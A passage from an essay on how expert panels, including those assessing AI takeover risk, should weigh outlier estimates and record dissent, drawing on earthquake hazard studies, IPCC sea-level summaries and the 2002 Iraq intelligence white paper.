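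The two studies' medians were fairly close. Livermore's means were much higher at many sites, largely because of one ground-motion specialist, known in the literature as Expert 5, whose model predicted far stronger shaking than the other experts' models did. As an invented example, if four experts put the yearly chance of dangerous shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000, the median is 1 in 100,000 and the mean is about 1 in 5,000, with 96% of the mean coming from the fifth expert. Livermore went back to its experts, and its revised figures a few years later were lower and closer to the industry's.

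For roughly a decade from 1997, the regulator based its earthquake benchmark for new plants on the median, on which the two studies agreed better. This kept the benchmark from depending on one person, but it also meant that a minority of the ground-motion experts could not affect it much, whatever their reasons.

The Commission, the Department of Energy and the industry institute also set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out what had gone wrong. It reported in 1997 that the main pitfalls in such studies were "procedural rather than technical in character." Livermore had treated its experts largely as separate sources of numbers, which it then combined mechanically. SSHAC recommended a different procedure, and engineers still use versions of it.

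1. The organisers separate the roles. *Proponents* argue for a particular model, *resource experts* supply data, and *evaluators* judge all the models. One person can play more than one role but has to say which.
2. At a first workshop everyone identifies the questions that most affect the answer, and the organisers collect the data on them into one shared set.
3. At a second workshop the proponents present their models and the evaluators challenge them.
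4. Each evaluator gives weights to the models. They are supposed to represent the range of views that the informed technical community would hold if it had seen the same data, and not merely to defend their own.
5. The organisers calculate the result, show the evaluators which choices drive it, and let them revise their weights.
6. A team of integrators, or a facilitator in the largest studies, combines the evaluations and takes responsibility for the result, while independent reviewers watch the whole process.

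Under this procedure, Expert 5 would have had to explain his model to people who could challenge it, and would have learned that it largely determined the total. He might have revised it or persuaded the others. If he did neither, the facilitator could still ask how much of the wider field found his model reasonable. Each member of a panel of five gets 20% of the weight, so if only 2% of specialists share a member's view, that view gets ten times its share of the field. The facilitator could correct this by giving the view less weight, without excluding it.

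The full procedure takes years and costs millions of dollars, so few panels on AI could copy it, though they could borrow the separation of roles and the feedback on what drives the total. The procedure also gives the facilitator a lot of power. AI has no equivalent of the earthquake catalogue, so evaluators would have less to test the models against. Still, experience with earthquakes is a reason to be wary of throwing out high estimates just because they are high. In 2011 an earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its designers had allowed for, although the plant shut down safely. One earthquake can't show whose ground-motion model was best.

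### Noise that looks like dissent

Some outliers are errors, and surveys produce many of these because respondents don't have to explain their answers. Scientific American quotes Dietterich as doubting that most respondents to the AI Impacts survey were doing "a careful risk analysis". On a panel, other members can ask an expert why they said 50%, which is usually impossible with a survey respondent.

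Question wording has a large effect on estimates. The tournament's researchers also asked college graduates about the chance of extinction from AI. One group saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that researchers who type 5% mean something far smaller. In AI Impacts' answers to critics, she argues that someone who really believes 0.0001% would naturally type 0 or 1, and that the theory can't easily explain why so many others typed 10% or 50%. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't. To her knowledge, the effect has also turned up only once, and a list of rare accidents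 may bias answers downward just as a percentage scale biases them upward. Her reply is persuasive for the 5% median, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust any single wording.

Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% might really stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and says this hardly affects the median or the mean. She is right about the mean, which would fall by only 0.2 percentage points if a fifth of the respondents had typed 1% when they meant practically zero. But a geometric pool can change greatly depending on whether an answer is one in a thousand or one in a billion, so it works well only if forecasters are careful with very small numbers.

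Estimates of 50% pose a different problem. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in the 1990s that people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. If the tenth expert in the example meant that, the arithmetic mean of 5.9% comes almost entirely from an answer that wasn't a real estimate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about half and compares it to a coin toss. He has thought about the subject for years, so his 50% is unlikely to mean that he has no idea, but a panel should still ask him how he reached it.

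High estimates in the news are often answers to different questions as well. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three. Hubinger gave over 10% for the next decade, and Irving gave 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. Averaging 10%, 50% and 70% gives 43%, which isn't an estimate for any one time frame or set of conditions.

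A panel can catch many mistakes and misunderstandings before it pools any estimates. It can fix the event, the deadline and the assumptions about policy, then ask for each estimate both as a percentage and as "1 in X". Experts whose two answers disagree can choose which one to keep. The panel can then ask the highest and lowest estimators for the main steps behind their figures, which will usually expose any slips and give outliers a chance to present any argument they have. It should ask the same of the people in the middle, since an expert who copied 5% from a headline also adds noise, which is likely to go unnoticed because the figure looks reasonable.

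### Could huge stakes admit any claim?

One objection to keeping outliers is that anyone could dictate policy by making a large enough threat. The threshold worked out earlier for including a view falls as the harm of omitting it rises. If that harm is a billion times the harm of including it, a view with a two-in-a-billion chance of being right qualifies. Averaging adds to the problem. Among 1,000 people, one who is certain that the world will end raises the arithmetic mean by 0.1 percentage points, which amounts to eight million expected deaths when eight billion lives are at stake. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal into handing over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

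Pooling doesn't require giving every estimate equal weight. An expert's weight should be the chance that their model is right, and a person with no mechanism and no knowledge of the subject has given no reason for a weight of even one in a thousand. This is why assessors should apply the checklist for credible minorities before pooling. Credence in an unsupported claim also has to fall as the size of the claim grows, because anyone can invent a large number. If an assessor gave a stranger's claim the same credence whether the stranger threatened a thousand deaths or a trillion, the stranger could gain more influence over the estimate just by naming a larger number.

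Baseless claims also tend to come in opposite pairs. One person can assert that building a machine will destroy the world, and another can assert, on equally little evidence, that failing to build it will. However large the stakes, neither claim gives the assessor a reason to act without evidence that favours one over the other. The assessor uses the checklist to look for that evidence.

The risk of AI takeover is not negligible even on sceptical estimates. The superforecasters were the sceptical side in the tournament, and their median estimate of 0.38% for extinction still implies about 30 million expected deaths among eight billion people. If an assessor gave that estimate only a one-in-ten chance of being right and otherwise put the risk at zero, the expected deaths would still be three million. Governments routinely act on risks of 1 in 1,000 and well below. This calculation doesn't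 settle which safeguards to buy, because that depends on how much of the risk each would remove.

None of these answers gives a cut-off. Most people would ignore a chance of one in a trillion and take one in a thousand seriously, but philosophers have not agreed on where in between a probability becomes small enough to neglect, or whether any does. A panel that wants a cut-off will have to choose one, and should do so before its members submit their estimates, because afterwards everyone can see whose view it excludes.

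## Minority reports and other formal ways to record dissent

Even when a panel chooses its members fairly and reports the full spread of their estimates, a member may not accept the final text. That member can give in, resign or, if the rules allow it, publish the disagreement. A minority report is a signed or attributed statement of dissent that a body publishes with its main report. Scientific bodies that advise governments have had rules on recording dissent for decades, but most bodies that assess AI have weaker rules or none.

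### The IPCC and the InterAcademy Council's review

The IPCC has separate rules for recording dissent by governments and by scientists. Governments approve its summaries line by line and try to reach consensus. If they can't, the IPCC's principles require that "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". In 2007, for example, the summary on cutting emissions estimated how much electricity nuclear power could supply by 2030, with the footnote "Austria could not agree with this statement." The footnote gave no reason, so readers could not tell whether Austria doubted the figure or disliked nuclear power.

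Lead authors, the scientists who write the chapters, must record views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view" if those views are scientifically or technically valid. But the lead authors judge which views are valid, and a scientist in the minority has no right to a separate statement.

The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010 after the error about Himalayan glaciers. It found that authors had not properly considered some of the reviewers' comments on the glacier passage. It warned that authors tend to give too much weight to their own views, and recommended that they "explicitly document that a range of scientific viewpoints has been considered". Such a record would let outsiders check what the authors had looked at, but it would not give dissenting authors space to state their views.

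### Committees that print dissent

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, ask their committees for consensus but let members publish a dissent. In a 2002 report on fuel economy, most of the committee concluded that making cars smaller and lighter in the 1970s and early 1980s had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra road deaths in 1993. David Greene and Maryann Keller thought the link between weight and safety was too uncertain to support such a figure, and they give their reasons in an appendix. The finding itself attributes the estimate to "all but two members of the committee", so anyone who reads it learns of the dissent and how many members shared it. The US road safety agency later found a weaker link between weight and deaths in newer cars, which gives the dissenters some support but doesn't settle the figure for 1993.

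The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) decides by majority vote, and the law that created it requires minority opinions to be recorded. The European Commission's scientific committees have a similar practice. The one on consumer safety includes a heading for minority opinions in its reports even when there are none, so that readers can tell agreement from an omission.

A recorded dissent can have practical consequences. In 2009 two EFSA experts dissented from an opinion on antibiotic resistance genes in genetically modified plants because they were less sure than their colleagues that the genes were harmless. The Commission then authorised a potato containing one of these genes, without first giving the national representatives who vote on such products an amended proposal that reflected the new opinion. In 2013 an EU court annulled the authorisation. The judges reasoned in part that the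 opinion and its minority statements contained more doubt than earlier opinions, so the representatives might have voted differently.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff file a "differing professional opinion", a formal objection to the "prevailing staff view" on a technical, legal or policy matter. A small panel of other employees examines the objection, and the objector can propose candidates for one of the seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must decide the matter and give reasons. The objector can then appeal.

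In 2013 Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure to argue that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted the plant shut down until its owner showed that the equipment would survive the shaking. The panel disagreed, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. The agency answered him in full, but the process took more than a year.

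| Body | Who may dissent | By name? | Where it appears | Must the majority answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, governments | Any member government | Yes | Usually a footnote | No |
| IPCC, scientists | Nobody, but lead authors must report valid rival views | No | The chapter | No, although authors respond to reviewers' comments |
| US National Academies | Any committee member | Yes | Usually an appendix | No |
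| EFSA and the Commission's committees | Any member | Normally yes | The opinion itself | No |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Any employee | The employee can ask to withhold the name from the published file | A separate file | Yes |

Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to answer a dissent, and it does so in a separate file that readers of the original decision may never see. The National Academies and EFSA publish dissents where readers will find them, but the majority does not have to respond.

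### The International AI Safety Report's one recorded dissenter

The British government published rules for the *International AI Safety Report* when it commissioned the report. The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives Bengio, as chair, the final decision on the scope, the writers and the wording. He and the secretariat must first try to reach consensus among the advisory panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate. The panel then sees a near-final draft, and any member who still disagrees can have their view noted in the report "as footnotes or at an appendix".

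The interim edition of Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) has a page headed "Differing views" between the chair's closing note and the glossary. It contains two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, and no reply to them. He thought the report's tone was excessively negative and could make the outlook seem bleak whatever people did, which might weaken its influence on policymakers. He also wanted later editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, information and democracy, and called the lack of any discussion of human rights assessments a significant omission.

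Seoighe complained about tone and asked for more attention to certain harms. On this evidence, he was not a sceptic about catastrophic risk. The 2025 edition was closer to what he had asked for, with sections on bias, privacy and the environment. But Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI, and left broader concerns to other bodies such as the UN panel.

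The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions of the *International AI Safety Report* list no section for differing views, though such views may still appear in footnotes, which the rules also allow. In the 2025 edition (Bengio, 2025), the contributing experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they attached no names or numbers to these disagreements.

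The right to dissent also belongs to the wrong people for a dispute about AI takeover. Only the nominees have it, not the writers or the senior advisers, who include both Narayanan and Russell. The writing team takes up reviewers' comments "where appropriate", and if it rejected a comment from either man, he would have no right to record his dissent in a footnote.

It is also uncertain which rules on dissent now apply. The 2024 rules were written for the two versions of the first report and were due for review before any others. The UK Government's web page on the *International AI Safety Report*, last updated in July 2025, still describes them as the report's principles and says the report can note dissenting views.

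### The UN panel

In the United Nations report of July 2026, the panel describes its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". Its disclaimer says that the text is a broad consensus and commits no member to every point, but doesn't identify the points anyone rejected. The panel could use the same words whether one member doubted a minor statistic or fifteen rejected the finding on control.

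The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers the election of chairs, members' conflicts of interest and the yearly report. It contains no rule on voting or dissent and does not mention documenting disagreements, so the panel's account of its mandate is more demanding than the resolution. Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles for the panel. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

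A plenary of all member governments sets the IPCC's rules, while the UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to work out their own. They can therefore adopt a good dissent procedure without asking anyone, since the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the UN's *FAQ*. But the panel first met in March 2026 and published its report in July, which left little time for writing rules. Tucker and colleagues complain that the report doesn't explain how the panel settles its text when members disagree. They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus, its treatment of minority positions and its responses to expert feedback.

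### The EU panel and the Oxford proposal

The EU AI Act's scientific panel works under Implementing Regulation 2025/454. Article 8, reproduced in the European Union's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), requires the panel to adopt its rules of procedure by simple majority, in agreement with its secretariat, and to review them at least every two years. The rules must cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which members who don't respond to a draft by a deadline count as accepting it. Article 8 does not require a rule on minority opinions, but the panel could add one. The EU has had a model for such a rule in the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) since 2002.

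A silence procedure, which counts silence as approval, can make agreement look much stronger than it is. Suppose 60 members receive a draft, 20 approve it, 5 object and 35 don't answer. The result is 55 of the 60, or 92%, in favour, though only a third have endorsed the text. Some of the 35 may have agreed, some may have been too busy to read it, and some may have disagreed but preferred not to object. On a panel that can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, silence could hide doubts about an alert as easily as support for one that failed.

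Before the General Assembly created the UN panel, Morse, Trager and Lall proposed more detailed rules in a University of Oxford paper, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the yearly report by consensus and would by custom include "all credible positions on an issue". A council of 40 governments would then review it. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority. The council would approve the final report by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Separate councils for industry and civil society could add footnotes only if their members were unanimous.

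Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to reservations, which let a country sign a treaty while rejecting one of its paragraphs. If 40 governments took part, 27 would have to agree to change a sentence, so one hostile government could record an objection without weakening the text. They favor voting because a yearly report can't wait for negotiations like those the IPCC goes through every six or seven years.

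The proposal's weakness is that it gives the right to dissent to governments, which are less likely than the experts to have a scientific reason for dissenting. A dissenting expert on the committee would need colleagues to count the position as credible. The working groups would approve their reports by a two-thirds vote, so 5 members of a group of 15 could be outvoted with no record of their dissent. The unanimity rule would also let one company on the industry council block a footnote that the others wanted. The General Assembly left out the government council, and with it the footnotes.

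### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

Some panels try to get dissent by appointing a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the group. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a person who really disagrees.

Her earlier work concerned how a minority affects other people's thinking. In a 1987 experiment with Julianne Kwan, people in groups of four saw strings of letters containing a word in capitals, such as DOG, and named the first word they noticed. The experimenters then told some participants that three of the four had first noticed the word spelled backwards, in this case GOD, and told others that only one had. Everyone then looked for as many words as possible in new strings. Those who thought the majority had read backwards did the same and neglected other methods. Those who thought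 only one person had done so searched forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words overall.

In 2001 Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates. Groups discussed a problem while one member argued against the rest, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenters had openly assigned the role. The sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of three versions of the devil's advocate did. In a related study, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for what they already believed. One likely explanation is that nobody has to change an advocate's mind, so the group can listen and then continue as before.

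These were short tasks in small groups, mostly with students, so the results may not carry over to experts who work together for months. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments on business decisions also found that groups with a devil's advocate did better than groups that simply followed an expert's recommendation. An assigned critic is probably better than none, but asking one member to argue the other side can't make up for choosing a panel in which everyone, or no one, doubts the risk of AI takeover.

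In the experiments, the dissenter influenced the others' thinking because they were still discussing the problem. A dissenting statement that reaches the panel after the text is final may inform readers, but it comes too late to improve the majority's reasoning.

### What formal dissent costs

A dissent procedure can delay a report. If a panel has to answer every objection, a determined member can keep raising new ones, as scientists who manufacture doubt for companies have done. A procedure as thorough as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's would also take too long for the UN panel, whose first report was due within about four months. A panel can limit the delay by allowing each dissenter one statement by a fixed date and the majority one reply.

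Members may also dissent for attention. Journalists usually find a quarrel more interesting than an agreed paragraph, so one dissenter among forty can get half the coverage, which creates false balance. Even a private procedure carries this risk. The Associated Press obtained Peck's paper on Diablo Canyon while his appeal was still open, and campaigners against the plant cited it. Peck seems to have acted in good faith, and the publicity isn't evidence against that. But a panel should expect outsiders to use any dissent, and can prepare by printing the number of members on each side next to the dissent.

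The third worry is that a chair who fears a public dissent will weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Suppose nine of ten members would call a risk "likely" and the tenth would go no further than "possible". A chair who insists on unanimity has to write "possible". Texts are weakened without formal dissent too. The economist Robert Stavins complained in 2014 that governments had approved part of an IPCC summary on international cooperation only after deleting almost 75% of the text, because each could object to whatever made it uncomfortable. A footnote recording the objection gives such an objector an alternative to a veto. On balance, a right to dissent should make the main text clearer, provided the chair doesn't treat a dissent as a personal failure.

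Dissenting may also harm a person's career. In 2018 an internal study at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that some employees who had filed objections believed the agency had punished them, for example in performance reviews. According to Oweke, four of the forty members of the UN's AI panel hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. One of them might hesitate to sign a dissent saying that the companies are losing control of their systems, and a researcher funded by a safety charity might hesitate to sign one saying that the danger is exaggerated.

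Anonymity would protect dissenters, but readers need to know their expertise and interests. As a compromise, an outsider could hold a dissenter's name and confirm a short description, such as "a machine-learning researcher employed by an AI developer". This offers less protection on a small panel, where colleagues could probably guess who the dissenter is.

Finally, the majority can use a minority report as an excuse to stop listening, since nobody has to address an objection in the main text once it is in an appendix. This is the best argument for requiring the majority to reply to minority reports.

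### A procedure for an AI panel

The following procedure, which no AI panel has tried, combines EFSA's right to dissent, the National Academies' practice of giving the count in the finding itself, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's duty to answer dissent.

1. **Publish the rules before drafting starts.** They should cover who may dissent, by when and at what length.
2. **Poll the members on the main findings.** At the first full draft, each member privately marks every main finding "agree", "disagree" or "no view", and gives a reason for disagreeing. Someone outside the panel collects the answers and reports the totals.
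3. **Discuss the contested findings.** The members who disagree, or a colleague who speaks for them if they want to stay anonymous, put their case while the text can still change.
4. **Poll again on the near-final text.** The panel prints the result beside each main finding and counts people who didn't reply separately.
5. **Accept minority opinions.** Any member may submit up to 500 words, alone or with others. The opinion must identify the sentence it rejects, give reasons and evidence, and state what would change the dissenter's mind.
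6. **Answer them.** The lead authors write a reply of the same length or shorter. The dissenter may correct a misdescription but may not add new arguments.
7. **Print both together.** The report has a fixed heading for minority opinions, with "none" under it if there are none, and each contested finding refers to it.
8. **Return to them in the next edition.** The panel notes whether the evidence has moved towards the dissenter or away.

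With this procedure, the UN panel might have followed its finding that reliable methods of control are lacking with "33 members agree, 3 disagree, 4 did not reply" (the numbers are invented) and a reference to a minority opinion. A minister would see that the finding had strong support and could look up the three members' objections. On Mbeki's AIDS panel, Duesberg would still have had his 500 words, but they would have appeared alongside a count of the members' positions and a reply to his argument.

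A panel that adopts the procedure must first decide who may dissent. Limiting dissent to members is simple and keeps the number of opinions small. Including writers and senior advisers would let Narayanan or Russell dissent, but a report with over a hundred contributors might then receive dozens of statements. To reduce that number, the panel could ask advisers to find, say, three co-signatories, or to join an opinion that a member has already submitted. Requiring members to find co-signatories would be a mistake, because the only sceptic on a panel would then be unable to dissent.

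A panel also has to decide whether its chair can refuse to publish a dissenting opinion. If the chair has no power to refuse, the panel might have to print libel or advertising, but a chair with full discretion could suppress the dissent that the procedure exists to protect. Instead, an outside reviewer could check whether each opinion meets the published conditions and leave its merits for the lead authors to address in their reply.

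The hardest choice is whether members must sign their dissents. A panel could require names, as the National Academies and EFSA do in practice, on the grounds that members accept a public role when they join. Or it could make signing the default and let members request anonymity if they give a reason. The second option suits AI better at present because so many experts depend on a few companies or funders. But if most dissents are anonymous, readers will have little way to judge them, and the panel should reconsider the rule at its next review.

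## Putting the minority view into the report and its summary

A panel can print its members' dissents in the full report and still lose them in the summary, which is what ministers and journalists mostly read. In two well-documented cases, experts wrote down their doubts but most readers missed them. As a result, the IPCC's 2007 range for sea level rise looked too reassuring and the American government's 2002 white paper on Iraq's weapons looked too alarming.

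### The sea-level range of 2007

The IPCC (2007) projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm over about a century, ending in the 2090s. Most of the projected rise came from water expanding as it warms, and much of the rest from melting glaciers. The panel had no good model of how the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets into the sea can speed up, although observers had recently seen this happen in parts of them. It therefore assumed the ice would keep flowing at its 1993–2003 rate, and left any further acceleration out of the range.

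In their summary, the authors headed the column of figures "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Below it they explained that the upper figures would rise by another 10 to 20 cm if ice flow sped up in step with temperature, and that "larger values cannot be excluded". The missing uncertainty was mostly upward, since the IPCC authors noted in a chapter of the full report that the projection would fall by only 2 cm if the recent acceleration proved temporary.

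Many journalists treated the range as complete and reported that the IPCC had cut its highest projection from 88 cm in the 2001 report to 59 cm. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist in the German delegation, explained on the blog RealClimate (2007) why this was wrong. The 88 cm included 18 cm for uncertainty about land ice, and without it the old figure was 70 cm. Ending the projection in 2095 instead of 2100 lowers that to 65 cm, and using the new report's narrower margin of error lowers it to 62 cm. The comparable figure had therefore fallen by about 3 cm instead of 29, and scientists had become less sure about the ice.

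Rahmstorf found other gaps in the sea-level figures. The summary gave warming of up to 6.4 °C, but its sea-level figures assumed at most 5.2 °C. He thought correcting this would add roughly 15 cm to the top of the range, and adding 20 cm for faster ice flow would bring it to about 94 cm. The models had also produced a rise of 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003, when the measured rise was 1.8 mm. The German delegates tried and failed to get this into the summary. They also proposed taking the ice-flow guess out of the figures so that readers could see what the table covered. Nobody supported this, partly because the authors could not recalculate the numbers quickly.

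### Why the authors left out the ice

Michael Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, was one of the main critics. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the search for agreement had focused policymakers on expected outcomes and away from extreme ones. They accepted that the full chapters explained the uncertainties, but wrote that the caveats in the summaries were "often cryptic or lost entirely" (reprinted in Grist). Oppenheimer told Peck (2007) that the IPCC "doesn't say the two things at once", and that the writer Bjørn Lomborg was using the published range to argue that sea level rise was no big deal.

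India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) excerpts a letter accusing Oppenheimer's group of "several misleading statements" about a premature drive for consensus. The complaint has some merit, since the summary did include the caveat about ice flow in the table's heading, though readers overlooked it.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed the scientists about how the decision came about. In 2001 the IPCC had given a very uncertain figure for how fast the West Antarctic ice sheet might break up in the long term. New observations showed that the ice could change quickly and undermined the models behind that figure, so the 2007 authors gave none. New writing teams and a new chapter structure made agreement harder, although nobody interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Other IPCC authors, writing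 on how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, had printed the full spread of competing estimates. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the ice authors could have done the same.

Judith Curry, a climate scientist who often accuses the IPCC of overconfidence, reached a similar conclusion. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), she wanted the report to include every plausible scenario, even rough calculations, and to explain what had changed since the last edition. Her support counts for more than O'Reilly's because Oppenheimer co-wrote both O'Reilly's study and the original criticism.

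He also co-wrote a third paper, with Brysse, Oreskes and others. *Climate change prediction* lists four choices that the 2007 authors had. They could have used the ice models with warnings, printed several rough estimates, called their figure a probable minimum, or held ice flow constant and left further changes out. They chose the last, which was the least alarming. Brysse and colleagues call this habit "erring on the side of least drama". The climate scientist James Hansen had already blamed "scientific reticence" for playing down the danger from ice sheets, and warned against "excessive caution" (Hansen 2007). But Brysse and colleagues point out that fear of being wrong alone should produce errors in both directions. Like Boykoff, they think scientists fear overstatement more, and they trace this to a profession that admires restraint and to critics who punish false alarms.

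In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell".

The evidence for a general habit is suggestive but thin. It comes from a handful of studies that compare old projections with later measurements and partly use the same data. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, erred in the other direction. Several of the 2007 authors also told interviewers that they had made the best judgement possible at the time. Estimates that allowed for faster ice flow were just appearing and had not yet passed peer review.

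The IPCC has since changed its approach. In 2013 it included an estimate for faster ice flow, and the top of the range for the highest-emission scenario rose to 98 cm by 2100. Abraham (2013), in *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise*, took the update as a sign that the earlier projections had been too low. In its 2021 summary, the IPCC gave a likely range of up to about one metre for the highest-emission scenario, and said in the same paragraph that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets.

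### The Iraq estimate

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons. The CIA published an unclassified white paper with almost the same key judgments that month. Senate Intelligence Committee staff compared the two line by line for the committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

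The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, had dissented on the main nuclear question. It did not think Iraq's activities made a compelling case that the country was pursuing an "integrated and comprehensive approach" to getting nuclear weapons. In the classified estimate, a pointer to INR's view followed the statement that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. The white paper kept the statement but dropped the pointer and INR's view. It also stated, "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons", which is hard to reconcile with INR's dissent.

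The white paper kept part of a second dissent. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and the CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, where the government's nuclear experts worked, thought they probably weren't. The white paper said only that "some believe" the tubes were for conventional weapons, without naming an agency. It attributed the centrifuge view to "most", but that majority was weaker than it looked. It included two agencies that collect intelligence but don't weigh all the evidence, and the four agencies that do were split two against two.

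The white paper left out the third dissent. The Air Force had objected to the judgement that Iraq was developing a drone primarily to spread chemical or biological agents, because the drone's small size suggested it was for reconnaissance. Air Force intelligence was the agency mainly responsible for analysing drones, but the white paper said only that "most analysts" believed the drone was intended to spread biological agents.

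The drafters also removed expressions of doubt that didn't belong to any dissenter. They cut an admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile, and they deleted "we judge that", which turned judgments into statements of fact. They added "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to a sentence on Iraq's ability to deliver biological agents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, a committee aide said that senators asked two senior officials who had added those words, and neither could explain it. The committee's vice chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said the changes "broke all in one direction".

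Officials gave two reasons for the changes. The officer in charge said he had avoided "we" for style, because he didn't know whose name would be on the new paper. But a 1998 white paper had used "we" only once and still conveyed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests". Officials also said they never reveal disagreements between agencies in public documents, because a hostile government could learn which cover story people would believe. That is a serious reason, but the new paper had already revealed the cover story by mentioning conventional weapons, so leaving out the agencies' names hid only how well qualified the doubters were.

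An INR analyst who disagreed about the drones said his dissent was missing from the Air Force's footnote because the work moved so fast. Another said the key judgments didn't properly reflect the body of the estimate, which worried him because many readers read only those judgments.

The agencies' dissents were unusually serious. The Carnegie Endowment found more dissents to the key findings of this estimate than to those of any other declassified estimate. According to the National Security Archive (2004), the public could not read the original key judgments until July 2003, four months after the invasion. By then INR's doubts about the nuclear programme looked well founded. Publishing the dissents in 2002 would not have corrected everything, since the claims about chemical and biological weapons were also wrong, and there the public version had left out caveats about thin evidence. It is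 also unclear whether publishing them would have prevented the war, because Congress had received the classified version ten days before it voted.

The American officials erred towards more drama. A panel therefore has to check its own text for this kind of distortion, because always leaning towards the more worrying or the more reassuring version won't correct it.

### Drafting rules

The IPCC's summary said that its range was "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", but most readers can't tell from those words whether the omission amounts to a centimetre or a metre. The omission belongs beside the range and in the same units, as in "18 to 59 cm, or up to about 80 cm if ice flow speeds up with warming, and possibly more". GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* does this in a chart, with a dark bar for the models' range and a lighter extension for the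 ice.

A summary also has to include any dissent from the findings it repeats, though a clause may be enough. Before publication, someone on the panel should compare each sentence of the summary with the passage it condenses, as the Senate staff did afterwards. They should mark every doubt or disagreement that the summary has left out and anything it has added. A member of the minority is the best person for this job because they are most likely to notice what is missing.

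The clause should say who the dissenters are and give their reason. Readers of "some believe" will side with "most". They might have thought harder if the drafters had written that the government's own nuclear experts considered Iraq's aluminium tubes poor evidence of a nuclear programme and more likely meant for conventional rockets. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* recounts that both the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) and the Department of Energy judged rockets the likelier use.

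Finally, the panel should say what evidence would settle the dispute and when it might arrive. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and investigated what the tubes were for. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the UN's nuclear agency reported that the agency had found no sign that the tubes were for anything but rockets. Readers who already knew that experts disagreed about the tubes would have seen why this finding mattered.

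Sometimes no useful test will be available soon, and the panel should say so. *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017) found that Antarctica's current retreat shows little correlation with its changes late in the century. Watching the ice for a decade would therefore be a poor test of late-century projections.

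These rules make a summary longer, and opponents of the main finding will quote the doubts. When Peck raised this with Oppenheimer, Oppenheimer said he fully expected it, but that scientists who let it paralyse them would stop learning. Stating how many experts hold each view limits the damage, as it does with formal dissents.

### Three versions of a passage on AI takeover

Suppose a panel has one paragraph for AI takeover. This version commits false balance:

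> Experts are sharply divided over AI takeover. Some warn that superintelligent machines will almost certainly kill everyone, while others say technology companies invented the danger to sell their products. It is not yet clear who is right.

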